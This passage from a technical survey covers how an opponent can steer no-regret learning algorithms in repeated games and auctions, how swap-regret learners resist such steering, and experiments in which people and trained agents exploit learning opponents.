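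| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's choice since the previous line | Opponent's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | Right | 490 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | Right | 990 |

The opponent earns nothing for the first 500 rounds. When it switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within five rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the learner's best action in every round, but it did so badly against Top that its total payoff is 495 units behind Right's. Mid gains one unit on Right per round and draws level just as the game ends. The opponent earns 2 in each of those 495 rounds, which averages 0.99 per round over the whole game. This average approaches 1 as the small payoff in the top left cell shrinks.

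A learner that randomises reacts less sharply, but the plan still works. Against multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.001, the opponent earns about 0.92 per round over a million rounds, using 0.04 in place of 0.01. It loses some money at the start, before Left has a clear lead, and misses some profit after the switch, while that lead shrinks.

Even an oblivious adversary could carry out this plan.

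### The totals as a state to steer

A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on its totals, so Deng and colleagues treat those totals as a position that the opponent steers. Finding the opponent's best plan is then a problem in control theory, like finding the best route for a vehicle.

Only the differences between totals matter, so the position in the three-column game has two coordinates, Left's total minus Right's and Mid's total minus Right's. A round of Top moves the position by $(0.01, -1)$ and a round of Bottom moves it by $(-1, 1)$. The plane has three regions, one for each action that can lead. Under the plan above, the position moves from the origin to $(5, -500)$, then diagonally through the region where Right leads, and stops at $(-495, 0)$, on the border of the region where Mid leads.

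In general, a plan is a list of mixtures $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, each with the share $t_i$ of the game for which the opponent plays it. Each mixture moves the learner's totals in a straight line. If the opponent splits its plan wherever the lead changes, so that the learner plays a single action $b_i$ throughout step $i$, its average payoff per round is

$$U = \sum_i t_i\, u_O(x_i, b_i).$$

Let $U^*$ be the highest value that any plan can reach or approach. Deng and colleagues prove that in a long enough game, an opponent can earn as close to $U^*$ per round as it likes against every mean-based learner, and that no plan fixed in advance can guarantee more.

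They also simplify the search by merging consecutive steps in the same region, because only the average mixture matters there. Doubling the length of every step doubles the total payoff. They conjecture that, if the learner has $N$ actions, the best plan either takes at most $N$ steps or repeats a circuit of at most $N$ steps, with the steps possibly getting longer on each lap.

The opponent cannot usefully repeat the three-column plan. Putting Left back in the lead after round 1,000 would take 49,500 rounds of Top, and the opponent would lose 2 in each of them because the learner would be playing Right. The opponent must therefore know roughly when the game will end. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) lists the long-run average, with no fixed end, as an open problem for games in general.

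### Where patience gains nothing

In a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, no plan earns the opponent noticeably more than $V$ per round. A no-regret learner does about as well as the best single reply to the overall mixture of actions the opponent played, so the opponent can't earn noticeably more than it would have by announcing that mixture. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that, against a large family of no-regret learners in a zero-sum game, an opponent who plays well earns at least $TV$ and at most $TV$ plus the learner's regret over $T$ rounds. In a million rounds of rock-paper-scissors with payoffs between −1 and 1, the standard bound for multiplicative weights limits the opponent's total profit to about 4,200, or 0.004 per round.

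An opponent needs almost no planning to profit from a no-regret learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if the opponent plays its best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round, its payoff falls short of the best possible plan's by at most the learner's regret.

A patient opponent also cannot beat $V$ when the learner has only two actions. With two actions, low ordinary regret implies low swap regret, and Deng and colleagues prove that any opponent gets at most about $V$ against a learner with low swap regret. The opponent in their game therefore could not beat $V$ without the third column.

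An opponent facing a two-action learner may still need some patience to reach $V$. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) gives an example with two rows and two columns. The opponent earns 1 when it plays the second row and the learner plays the second column. The learner earns 1 when it plays the second column and the opponent plays the first row. Otherwise, each earns nothing. If the opponent always plays the second row, both columns earn the learner nothing, so it keeps choosing evenly between them and the opponent earns 0.5 per round. The opponent does better by starting with the first row, which teaches the learner to play the second column. By Overman's formula for a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a million rounds, the best plan is to play the first row for about 6,900 rounds and then switch to the second. This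 earns 0.99 per round overall, compared with the Stackelberg value of 1.

### Selling to a learning buyer

The idea of luring a learner and then profiting from it began with work on auctions. Braverman and colleagues consider a seller who offers one item in each of $T$ rounds to a single buyer. In their example, the item's value to the buyer is drawn at random each round. Half the time the item is worth only 1/4, and otherwise it is equally likely to be worth 1/2 or 1, so the average value is 1/2. A seller who charges a fixed price can earn at most 1/4 per round on average, and prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all achieve this.

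Suppose the buyer learns what to bid with a mean-based algorithm, keeping separate totals for each value. The seller accepts only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing and costs nothing, while a bid of 1 gets the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second.

- When the item is worth 1, the buyer never pays more than its value, so it buys throughout.
- When it is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 on each early purchase and loses 1/2 on each late one. Its total for bidding 1 stays positive until the very end, so it also buys throughout.
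- When it is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 on each early purchase and loses 3/4 on each late one. It stops buying two-thirds of the way through the game.

The seller earns $T/3$, compared with $T/4$ from a fixed price. By adding more bids and staggering their cheap and expensive periods, the seller can get the buyer to buy in every round while leaving the buyer almost no net gain. The seller then earns nearly $T/2$, the item's full value to the buyer. A single schedule, fixed in advance, achieves this whatever the distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

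These schemes rely on buyers willing to bid more than the item is worth to them. Many real auction formats never reward such a bid. If the buyer never bids above value, the seller in the example can still earn $7T/24$, which is less than $T/3$ but more than $T/4$. The seller's best design for such buyers is an auction where the winner pays its own bid and the minimum bid falls over time.

Braverman and colleagues argue that it is obviously foolish for the buyer to keep paying 1 for something worth 1/2 only if you know the price schedule. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. The researchers also cite an earlier study that found advertisers' bids on Bing were largely consistent with no-regret learning, though not necessarily the mean-based kind.

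### How hard is it to find the best plan?

In auctions, researchers found good plans by exploiting the structure of the problem. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that no efficient method works for every game if P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Under this assumption, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $T$ can always find a sequence of actions that earns within $cT$ of the best sequence against multiplicative weights.

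The proof turns a version of the travelling-salesman problem into a game in which a good plan reveals a short tour. For that version, finding a tour is known to be hard only when it must be within about 0.1 per cent of the shortest, so the proof alone may not rule out fast methods that come very close to the best plan.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis closed much of this gap in October 2026. Their theorem covers a broad class of mean-based learners and holds even if the opponent may randomise. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are linked. In the corresponding game, the opponent must "activate" a point, which earns nothing, before it can "harvest" it. If it activates two linked points, the learner switches to actions that give the opponent nothing. The numbers in the proof imply that, for these games, no fast method can guarantee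 the opponent even a third of what the best plan earns.

Overman found that planning against a learner is still hard in a much narrower class, *rank-one games*, where the two players' payoffs in each cell add up to a number for the row times a number for the column. Nash equilibria of these games are easy to compute, but planning is hard even if the opponent only wants the best single mixture to play in every round.

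These results offer a learner little protection. The theorems show that some games are hard, but those games have many actions and finely tuned payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether a little random noise in the payoffs would make them easy. Efficient plans already exist for auctions, contracts and some very small games. The Stackelberg value is also easy to compute in any two-player game, and an opponent can earn about that much against any no-regret learner. Finally, an opponent can profit without finding the best plan, and anyone can work out a plan like Top-then-Bottom by hand.

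A learner is better protected if it keeps its payoffs secret, because an opponent who doesn't know them has to experiment. A mean-based learner's long memory lets an informed opponent steer it, but also makes it harder to experiment on, because it responds to its whole history instead of to the latest experiment. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) deals with this by having the opponent change its play in small steps. The method finds a mixture that is approximately the best among similar ones, but the number of steps grows exponentially with the accuracy required.

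### Predictable or exploited?

In *Mean-Based Algorithms* (June 2026), Durmann and Kleber objected to the usual reading of the three-column game. They calculated the learner's payoff under the Top-then-Bottom plan and found that the learner's regret is sublinear. They concluded that mean-based learners are not necessarily "exploitable" and are better described as "predictable".

Their calculation is right. In the 1,000-round example, the learner earns 5 units from Left in the first half, loses them in the next five rounds, and then earns 0 from Right until the end, for a total of 0. The best single action, Mid or Right, would also have earned 0, so the learner has no regret. In the million-round version, multiplicative weights ends with a regret of only about 400. Policy regret is no higher, because the opponent fixed its plan in advance.

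Playing Mid instead of Right in the last 495 rounds would have earned the learner 495, but an opponent who expected that switch would not have played Bottom for so long. It would have settled for a plan worth the Stackelberg value of 0, such as playing Top throughout, which gives the learner 0.01 per round, or mixing Top and Bottom equally, which gives the learner nothing. Being predictable therefore reduced this learner's total by at most about 10 units over 1,000 rounds, while the opponent gained 990. In Overman's game, being predictable even helps the learner. With the numbers above, the learner earns about 6,200 during the training rounds, but it would earn nothing against an opponent who always played the second row.

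In the auction, by contrast, the buyer keeps an average of 1/4 per round at a fixed price of 1/4, and 1/8 at a fixed price of 1/2. Under the seller's best scheme, the buyer keeps almost nothing and the seller's revenue nearly doubles. (A fixed price of 1 would also leave the buyer with nothing, so the size of the loss depends on which of the three equally profitable prices the seller would otherwise have charged.) The buyer still has no regret, because no other fixed bid would have done noticeably better under the same scheme. One therefore can't tell from low regret alone whether an opponent has exploited a learner. That requires comparing the learner's payoff with what it would have earned from the same opponent by using a different algorithm.

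## Which learners give an opponent nothing to gain from patience?

In the three-column game, playing Top and then Bottom works because the learner keeps playing Right for 495 rounds in which Mid would have given it a higher payoff. Ordinary regret does not measure this mistake because Mid does no better than Right over the whole game.

*Swap regret* catches it by allowing a different substitute for each action. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the opponent's and the learner's actions in round $t$, and $u_L$ is the learner's payoff, then

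$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_f \sum_{t=1}^T \bigl(u_L(a_t, f(b_t)) - u_L(a_t, b_t)\bigr),$$

where the rule $f$ names a substitute for each action, possibly the action itself. In the 1,000-round example, the figures are as follows.

| Rounds in which the learner played | Learner's total | Total if it had played Left | Total if it had played Mid | Total if it had played Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
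| Left (500 of Top, 5 of Bottom) | 0 | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| Right (495 of Bottom) | 0 | −495 | 495 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | −495 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing Right with Mid and leaving Left alone would have gained 495, so the swap regret is about $T/2$, although the ordinary regret is zero.

### Why low swap regret caps the opponent's earnings

If a learner's swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, no opponent can average more than about the Stackelberg value $V$ per round. Deng and colleagues prove this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action.

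1. Take all the rounds in which the learner played some action $b$, and let $x^b$ be the mixture of actions that the opponent played in them.
2. If another action would have done much better against $x^b$, replacing $b$ with it would have gained a lot, and the learner's swap regret would be high. So $b$ must be close to a best response to $x^b$, unless the learner hardly ever played it.
3. If $b$ is a best response to $x^b$, the opponent could have announced $x^b$ in advance and received the same average payoff. By the definition of $V$, that payoff is at most $V$.
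4. This holds for every action the learner played, so the opponent's average over the whole game is also at most $V$.

The argument uses only the record of what both sides played, so it also holds against an opponent who reacts to everything the learner does. Like the guarantees for ordinary regret, it does not hold against an attacker who falsifies payoffs.

Hartline explains how such a learner escapes the trap in the three-column game. For each action, the learner keeps a separate record of the payoffs the alternatives would have given while it was playing that action. When it moves from Left to Right, its record for Right is still empty, so Mid's 500 bad rounds against Top don't count. Each round of Bottom then adds 1 to Mid's total and nothing to Right's, and the learner soon moves to Mid, where the opponent loses 2 per round.

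### Building such a learner

The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. As Hartline presents it, a learner with $k$ actions runs $k$ copies of the algorithm, one for each action. Each round has four steps.

1. Every copy recommends a probability for each of the $k$ actions. Let $q_{ab}$ be the probability that copy $a$ recommends for action $b$.
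2. The learner finds probabilities $\alpha$ that satisfy $\alpha_b = \sum_a \alpha_a q_{ab}$ for every action $b$.
3. It draws its action from $\alpha$.
4. It reports the round's payoffs to each copy $a$, multiplied by $\alpha_a$.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. Copy A recommends A with probability 0.9, and copy B recommends A with probability 0.3. The learner then plays A with probability 0.75, because $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. It reports three quarters of each payoff to copy A and one quarter to copy B.

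The condition in step 2 means that playing each action $a$ with probability $\alpha_a$ is equivalent to picking copy $a$ with probability $\alpha_a$ and playing the action it outputs. Each copy has low ordinary regret, so on its share of the game it earns nearly as much as any fixed substitute for its action would have. Adding up these $k$ guarantees bounds the learner's regret against every substitution rule.

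Guaranteeing low swap regret makes learning slower. With well-chosen copies, swap regret per round is at most $2h\sqrt{(k\ln k)/n}$ after $n$ rounds, where $k$ is the number of actions and $h$ is the largest payoff. The bound for ordinary regret is the same without the factor $k$ inside the root. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 10 per cent of the largest payoff for swap regret and 3 per cent for ordinary regret. The swap-regret bound takes 100,000 rounds to fall to 3 per cent.

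Even a small swap regret can leave the opponent a large advantage. Hartline shows that if the learner's swap regret per round is $r$, the opponent earns at most $V + Cr$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the game. In the following game, with the opponent's payoff listed first, $C$ is $1/\epsilon$.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, $\epsilon$ |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

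The opponent profits only when it plays Up and the learner plays Left, but the learner's best response to Up is Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.001$ and the learner uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.001. (With only two actions, this algorithm has low swap regret without any copies.) If the opponent plays Up in every round, the learner's odds of playing Right rise only from 1 to about 2.7 over a million rounds, and the opponent earns an average of 0.38 per round. Over ten million rounds, the average falls to 0.07.

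The learner loses only about 380 units in a million rounds of this game. It would learn a thousand times faster if it divided its payoffs by their true maximum of 0.001, but that wouldn't be safe if the opponent had another move that put a full unit at stake.

### What a learning algorithm puts on offer

Low swap regret limits what the opponent earns, but this doesn't settle whether it is also good for the learner. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies that question by looking at the outcomes each algorithm makes possible.

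An outcome here is a list of the share of rounds in which each pair of actions occurred. In the three-column game, it consists of six shares that add up to 1. These shares determine both players' average payoffs, regardless of the order of the rounds. An algorithm's *menu* is the set of outcomes that an opponent can bring about against it in the long run, together with all averages of these outcomes. By committing to an algorithm, the learner in effect lets the opponent choose from its menu.

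Top-then-Bottom leads to an outcome that is roughly half Top with Left and half Bottom with Right. This outcome is on the menu of multiplicative weights but not on the menu of a learner with low swap regret, because Right is a poor response to Bottom. The low-swap-regret learner's menu contains only outcomes in which the opponent plays a fixed mixture and the learner plays a best response to it, and averages of those outcomes.

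All learners with vanishing swap regret have this same menu, as long as they have no weakly dominated actions. It is also the smallest menu that a no-regret learner can have. An opponent can always play a fixed mixture and wait for the learner to find the best response, so every no-regret learner's menu includes the resulting outcomes. A stricter form of regret therefore could not shrink the menu further.

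Menus can also be used to prove that only learners with low swap regret are safe. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) gives a short geometric proof. If a menu contains any outcome outside the smallest menu, then for some opponent payoffs that outcome is worth more than everything in the smallest menu, and so more than the Stackelberg value. An opponent with those payoffs would gain from a plan that changes over time.

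### Is the safe learner also the best one?

Suppose the learner knows its own payoffs but not the opponent's. The opponent knows the learner's algorithm and picks its favourite outcome from the menu, breaking ties in the learner's favour. One algorithm *Pareto-dominates* another if it earns the learner at least as much in the long run against every possible opponent, and strictly more against some. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm dominates it.

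Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every learner with vanishing swap regret is Pareto-optimal. Multiplicative weights is not, because in some games another algorithm dominates it.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a simple test of Pareto-optimality for no-regret learners whose menu has finitely many corners. An opponent who only wants to do harm can hold every no-regret learner down to the same worst payoff, the one it would get in a zero-sum game. Menus differ in how many outcomes give the learner this payoff, and a menu is Pareto-optimal exactly when it has no such outcomes beyond those in the smallest menu. Removing an extra worst outcome can only help the learner, because an opponent who would have chosen it must then choose something at least as good for the learner. They conjecture that the same test works for all no-regret menus.

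Adding other outcomes to the smallest menu gives infinitely many more Pareto-optimal learners. Some of these do better than the safe learner against particular opponents, since the opponent may choose an added outcome over one that is worse for the learner. The paper cites earlier work on contracts that found cases where both sides gain when the learner can be manipulated. In many games where another algorithm dominates multiplicative weights, that algorithm does not have low swap regret.

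A learner can add outcomes to its menu by making a conditional deal. The opponent signals its chosen outcome through its moves in the early rounds, and both sides then follow a schedule that leads to that outcome. If the opponent departs from the schedule, the learner switches to a safe algorithm for the rest of the game. This would suit a learner that has a good guess about the opponent's payoffs but needs protection in case the guess is wrong.

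Pareto-optimality alone is a weak reason to recommend a learner. A learner that always plays the action from its own best outcome, whatever the opponent does, is also Pareto-optimal, even though its regret may be very high. The case for low swap regret is stronger because low swap regret also limits how much any opponent can gain.

### Hidden types and several stages

The definition of swap regret becomes ambiguous when a learner's action is a plan for several situations. In the auction with random values, for example, the buyer's plan says what to bid at each value. Suppose that there are two values, high and low, and that the buyer bids 1 with probability one half at each of them. Two different mixtures of plans fit this behaviour:

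- half the time, the buyer bids 1 whatever the value, and half the time it bids 0 whatever the value;
- half the time, the buyer bids 1 only when the value is high, and half the time only when it is low.

Only one value comes up in each round, so nobody could tell these mixtures apart. But a substitution rule that replaces "bid 1 whatever the value" with some other plan changes the buyer's behaviour under the first mixture and has no effect under the second. Games with several stages, such as poker, have the same problem.

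One solution is to treat each complete plan as a separate action and require the learner to specify which one it is using. This protects the learner, but with ten values and ten possible bids there are ten billion plans. The number of rounds the known methods need grows exponentially with either the size of the game or the accuracy required. Researchers have proved that this exponential growth is unavoidable for games with several stages.

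Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proposed *profile swap regret* in 2025 as a way around this. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the learner's and the opponent's mixed plans in round $t$, and let $\phi$ be the average of all the pairs $x_t \otimes y_t$, which generalises the list of shares above. One can write $\phi$ as a weighted average of pairs $x_{(k)} \otimes y_{(k)}$ in many ways, and the definition uses the way that is most favourable to the learner:

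$$\text{Profile swap regret} = T \cdot \min \sum_k \lambda_k \Bigl(\max_{x^*} u_L(x^*, y_{(k)}) - u_L(x_{(k)}, y_{(k)})\Bigr).$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1, and the expression in brackets is what the learner would gain by switching to a best response to $y_{(k)}$. If profile swap regret is zero, the whole game is equivalent to a mixture of situations in which the learner played a best response. Each situation gives the opponent at most $V$, so the earlier argument for the cap still applies. The converse also holds, so in these games an opponent can gain nothing by changing its plan over time exactly when the learner's profile swap regret vanishes.

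The table compares this definition with three alternatives, from the easiest to satisfy to the hardest.

| Type of swap regret | How it deals with the ambiguity | Does a low value protect the learner? | Efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Allows only linear substitution rules, which treat both mixtures alike | Not always | Yes |
| Profile | Splits the average of the whole game in the learner's favour | Yes, if the learner sees the opponent's moves | Yes |
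| Polytope | Splits the learner's plan in each round in its favour | Yes, even if the learner sees only payoffs | None known in 2025 |
| Normal-form | Treats every complete plan as one action | Yes | None known in 2025 |

Calculating the profile swap regret of a finished game is NP-hard, so no fast method exists if P ≠ NP. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that keeps this regret at order $\sqrt{T}$ without calculating it.

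*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler and faster method. The learner compares the real game with an imaginary one in which it always plays a best response, and keeps a running total of the difference between the two. In each round, it solves a zero-sum game whose payoffs come from this total. The solution gives the learner its next move and a move for an imaginary opponent. The learner then records the imaginary opponent's move, and its own best response to that move, in the imaginary game. Whatever the real opponent does, the new difference can't point in the same direction as the total. Over $T$ rounds, the total therefore grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, and the average difference per round shrinks to zero.

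The method also keeps linear swap regret at order $d\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of quantities needed to describe the learner's plan. The earlier efficient algorithm for general games had a bound of at least order $d^4\sqrt{T}$, which is a thousand times larger for $d = 10$, ignoring constants. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on $d\sqrt{T}$ in general. But to reach this rate, the learner must first transform its set of plans into a standard shape, which may be slow.

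### Several learners at once

An opponent may face many learners at once, as the owner of an online marketplace does when each seller has its own pricing algorithm. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, show that an opponent can manipulate a group of learners even if each one has low swap regret. They call a group *jointly non-manipulable* if the opponent can't earn more in the long run by changing its strategy over time than by playing the best fixed mixture of actions.

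In their example, an opponent and two learners each choose 0 or 1 in every round. A learner earns 1 if it matches the opponent, and the opponent earns 1 if the learners choose differently. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method with the same settings and the same history, so they always compute the same probability $p$ of choosing 1. Each then draws its action independently, so their choices differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$.

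If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, neither number gets ahead, $p$ stays very close to 1/2, and the opponent earns almost exactly 0.5 per round. If it tosses a fair coin instead, one number is usually ahead by chance. Both learners then lean towards that number and disagree less often, so the opponent earns only about 0.485 per round in a long game. It earns even less with a biased coin, which gives one number a larger lead.

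The opponent gains little from alternating, and this does not hurt the learners, since each matches the opponent about half the time whether or not it alternates. The example shows that protecting each learner separately does not guarantee joint protection, but it is not evidence of serious harm. Separate protection fails because each learner's swap regret covers only substitutions among its own actions, while the opponent gains from how the two learners' actions relate to each other. If the learners shared private random numbers, they could act as a single player, and the two-player theory would apply again. However, competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

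Collina and colleagues also found a method that protects the group without shared random numbers and keeps each learner's swap regret low. Like the method of Anagnostides and colleagues, it keeps a running total of differences between the real game and an imaginary one. With several learners, however, solving a zero-sum game is not enough, so in each round the learners compute a Nash equilibrium of a game in which they have their real payoffs and the opponent's payoffs come from the running total. Each learner then plays its part of that equilibrium. After $T$ rounds, the outcome is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of the set containing all outcomes in which the opponent plays a fixed mixture and the learners are in equilibrium with one another, along with averages of those outcomes. A further modification lets the opponent reach each of these equilibrium outcomes, though not every average of them, by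 playing a fixed mixture. An average never gives the opponent a higher payoff than the best outcome in it, so the opponent gains nothing in the long run by varying its play over time. ChatGPT 5.6 produced the first version of the algorithm, including its key insights.

The learners must know one another's payoffs and follow the same procedure. If one stops following it, each of the others can still protect itself. Each learner compares the payoffs it receives with those it should expect if everyone is following the procedure. If they differ too much, it switches permanently to Blum and Mansour's method.

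Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round is slow in large games, and Collina and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this. Their proof starts from any two-player game and adds an opponent who profits whenever either player could gain by switching to another action. Learners who hold this opponent's profit close to zero must therefore be close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. If learners could always do this with fast computations and in a reasonable number of rounds, running them would be a fast way to find approximate equilibria of every two-player game. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

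The hardness result applies to games in general, and particular kinds of games can be much easier. For repeated single-item auctions, researchers have used the auction's structure to design efficient algorithms that protect the bidders.

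## Do people and trained agents discover how to steer a learner?

The opponent in the three-column game knows the learner's payoffs, its algorithm and roughly when the game will end. Most real opponents know much less at the start. In *Rage against the machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues (2010) had 550 people play a market game online against learning algorithms, without telling them how the algorithms worked.

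### People against five algorithms

Each person ran one of two firms selling the same product, and a computer ran the other. In each of 40 rounds, both firms chose a quantity at the same time. If the person produced $q$ units and the computer $r$, the person earned $(108-q-r)\,q$, or lost 1 per unit if the two firms together oversupplied the market. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 36 and earns 1,296. A firm that could commit to a quantity in advance would produce 54. The other firm's best reply would then be 27, and the leader would earn 1,458 and the follower 729.

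The computer used one of five rules, with some randomness in each.

| Algorithm | How it chose its quantity | People's average quantity | Its own average quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best reply to the person's last quantity | 52 | 28 |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to the mix of all the person's past quantities | 46 | 32 |
| Trial and error | Steps of 4 units, changing direction when profit fell | 49 | 32 |
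| Reinforcement learning | At random, favouring quantities that had earned the most in total | 47 | 36 |
| Imitate-the-best | Whichever firm's last quantity had earned more | 46 | 48 |

People earned more than every algorithm except imitate-the-best, mostly by overproducing until the computer cut back. Best response cut back almost at once. Fictitious play, which is essentially the mean-based learner that lost to Top-then-Bottom, took longer because it responds to the whole history of play. Experience also helped. Against best response, 20 per cent of first-time players produced at least 50 units in nearly every round, compared with 32 per cent of returning players.

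One player found something better than acting as leader, which was to repeat a cycle of four quantities against best response. Leaving out the randomness, the cycle works like this:

| Person's quantity | Computer's quantity | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The player floods the market at a small loss, the computer stops producing, and the player profits for three rounds while the computer recovers. The player averages 1,520 per round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle. This can go on indefinitely because the computer plays best response, which is not a no-regret learning rule. Against the same cycle, the computer would have earned about 92 more per round by producing a constant 26 units.

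People may have earned high profits by predicting the computer well rather than by steering it, so the researchers simulated a player that knows the computer's next move exactly but ignores how its own move affects later rounds. Experienced people did better than this player against best response, trial and error, and reinforcement learning, but somewhat worse against fictitious play. Luck explains much of the result for reinforcement learning, because that algorithm sometimes settled on very low quantities by chance. Nine of the ten highest scores came from games against it.

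Imitate-the-best resisted steering because it responds to overproduction by copying it, which is not what the person wants. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces more also earns more, so the imitator adopts the higher quantity. Dürsch's (2010) dissertation, *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, which includes the study, shows that even a fully informed opponent could do little. The plan that maximises the opponent's own profit earns 46,374 over 40 rounds, less than the 51,840 it would get in equilibrium, while the imitator earns 55,068. An opponent who only wants to beat the imitator can finish ahead by about 213 in total. But being hard to steer did not earn the imitator high profits. Profits on both sides fell as the game went on, and the most successful of the five algorithms was fictitious play, which people did exploit.

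The online players competed only for a place on a high-score table. An earlier version of the paper, *Rage Against the Machines* (2008), also reports laboratory sessions in which people earned money according to their profits. These people produced 42 units on average, compared with 49 for the online players, but still more than every algorithm except the imitator. People who were paid a fixed fee in the laboratory behaved like the online players, so the difference seems to come from the incentives rather than the setting.

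The same version compares these results with a similar market game between humans. People produced about 9 per cent less than the equilibrium quantity against other people, but 33 per cent more against computers, or 17 per cent more when paid for performance. Players may have thought it unfair to exploit another person, or expected a person to retaliate.

### Teaching and being taught

Economists call this kind of play *strategic teaching*. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2000) builds it into a model of how people play. The model starts from experience-weighted attraction (EWA), in which each action has a score based on the payoffs it has earned and, with less weight, those it would have earned when the player chose something else. A purely adaptive player follows these scores. Camerer and colleagues added a second group of players,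 who understand that others learn this way and take it into account. The mixed model described and predicted behaviour better than the purely adaptive one.

It also explains reputation differently from Sobel, because a patient sender can build up the trust of a receiver who only learns from past payoffs and need not think about the sender's motives. In *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho test a model of this kind, in which one long-term player faces a group of short-term players, some of whom simply learn from experience.

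Software can also take the teacher's role. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) developed adversaries that push people towards a target behaviour, using recurrent neural networks that model how people choose. They tested the adversaries in three tasks, which involved choosing between options, holding back a response, and making social decisions. In the choice task, the software looked up the rewards before each choice, so the adversary could adapt them to what the person had done so far. The researchers report that the attack succeeded in all three tasks. Such an adversary doesn't need to experiment on its victim as the market players did, because it can practise on the model first.

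### Differentiating through someone else's learning

Researchers usually test software agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. A no-regret learner that only picks between the two moves will end up defecting, because defecting always earns more in the current round. Most of the agents below instead learn a *policy*, which gives the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round and so lets them reward or punish the other player.

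A *naive learner* adjusts its policy to earn more against the other player's current policy, as if that policy were fixed. Two naive learners usually end up defecting. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which assumes that the other player is about to take a learning step and asks how to influence that step. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two players' policy settings, $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected payoffs, and $\eta$ the size of player 2's learning step, then player 1 moves $\theta_1$ in the direction

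$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} \;+\; \eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}.$$

The first term is the same as the naive learner's. The second term multiplies the effect of player 1's policy on player 2's next step by the value of that step to player 1.

For example, suppose doing a favour lowers a player's payoff by 1 and receiving one raises it by 3. Player 2 does a favour with probability $q$, and player 1 returns a fraction $r$ of the favours it receives. Then $V_1 = 3q - rq$ and $V_2 = 3rq - q$. At $q = r = 1/2$, the first term is $-0.5$, so a naive player 1 would return fewer favours. But player 2 raises $q$ by $\eta(3r-1)$ in its next step, and this increase grows by $3\eta$ for each unit of $r$. Each unit of $q$ is worth 2.5 to player 1, so the second term is $7.5\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the second term is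 0.75, which outweighs the $-0.5$, and player 1 returns more favours.

When two LOLA agents played each other in the prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists LOLA's main weaknesses. LOLA has to know the other player's learning rule, the second derivatives it uses are hard to estimate from samples, and it considers only the immediate effect on the other player's learning.

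Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, gets around these problems by treating each game as one move in a larger game. Before each game, an outer agent chooses the policy that an inner agent will play. The other player learns between games, and the outer agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its total over the whole series. It can therefore discover that losing a few early games leads to higher scores later. M-FOS thus treats steering as a control problem, but solves it by trial and error instead of calculation. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did better than agents based on LOLA. SHAPER, from 2024, merged the inner and outer agents into one recurrent network that needs only its own history.

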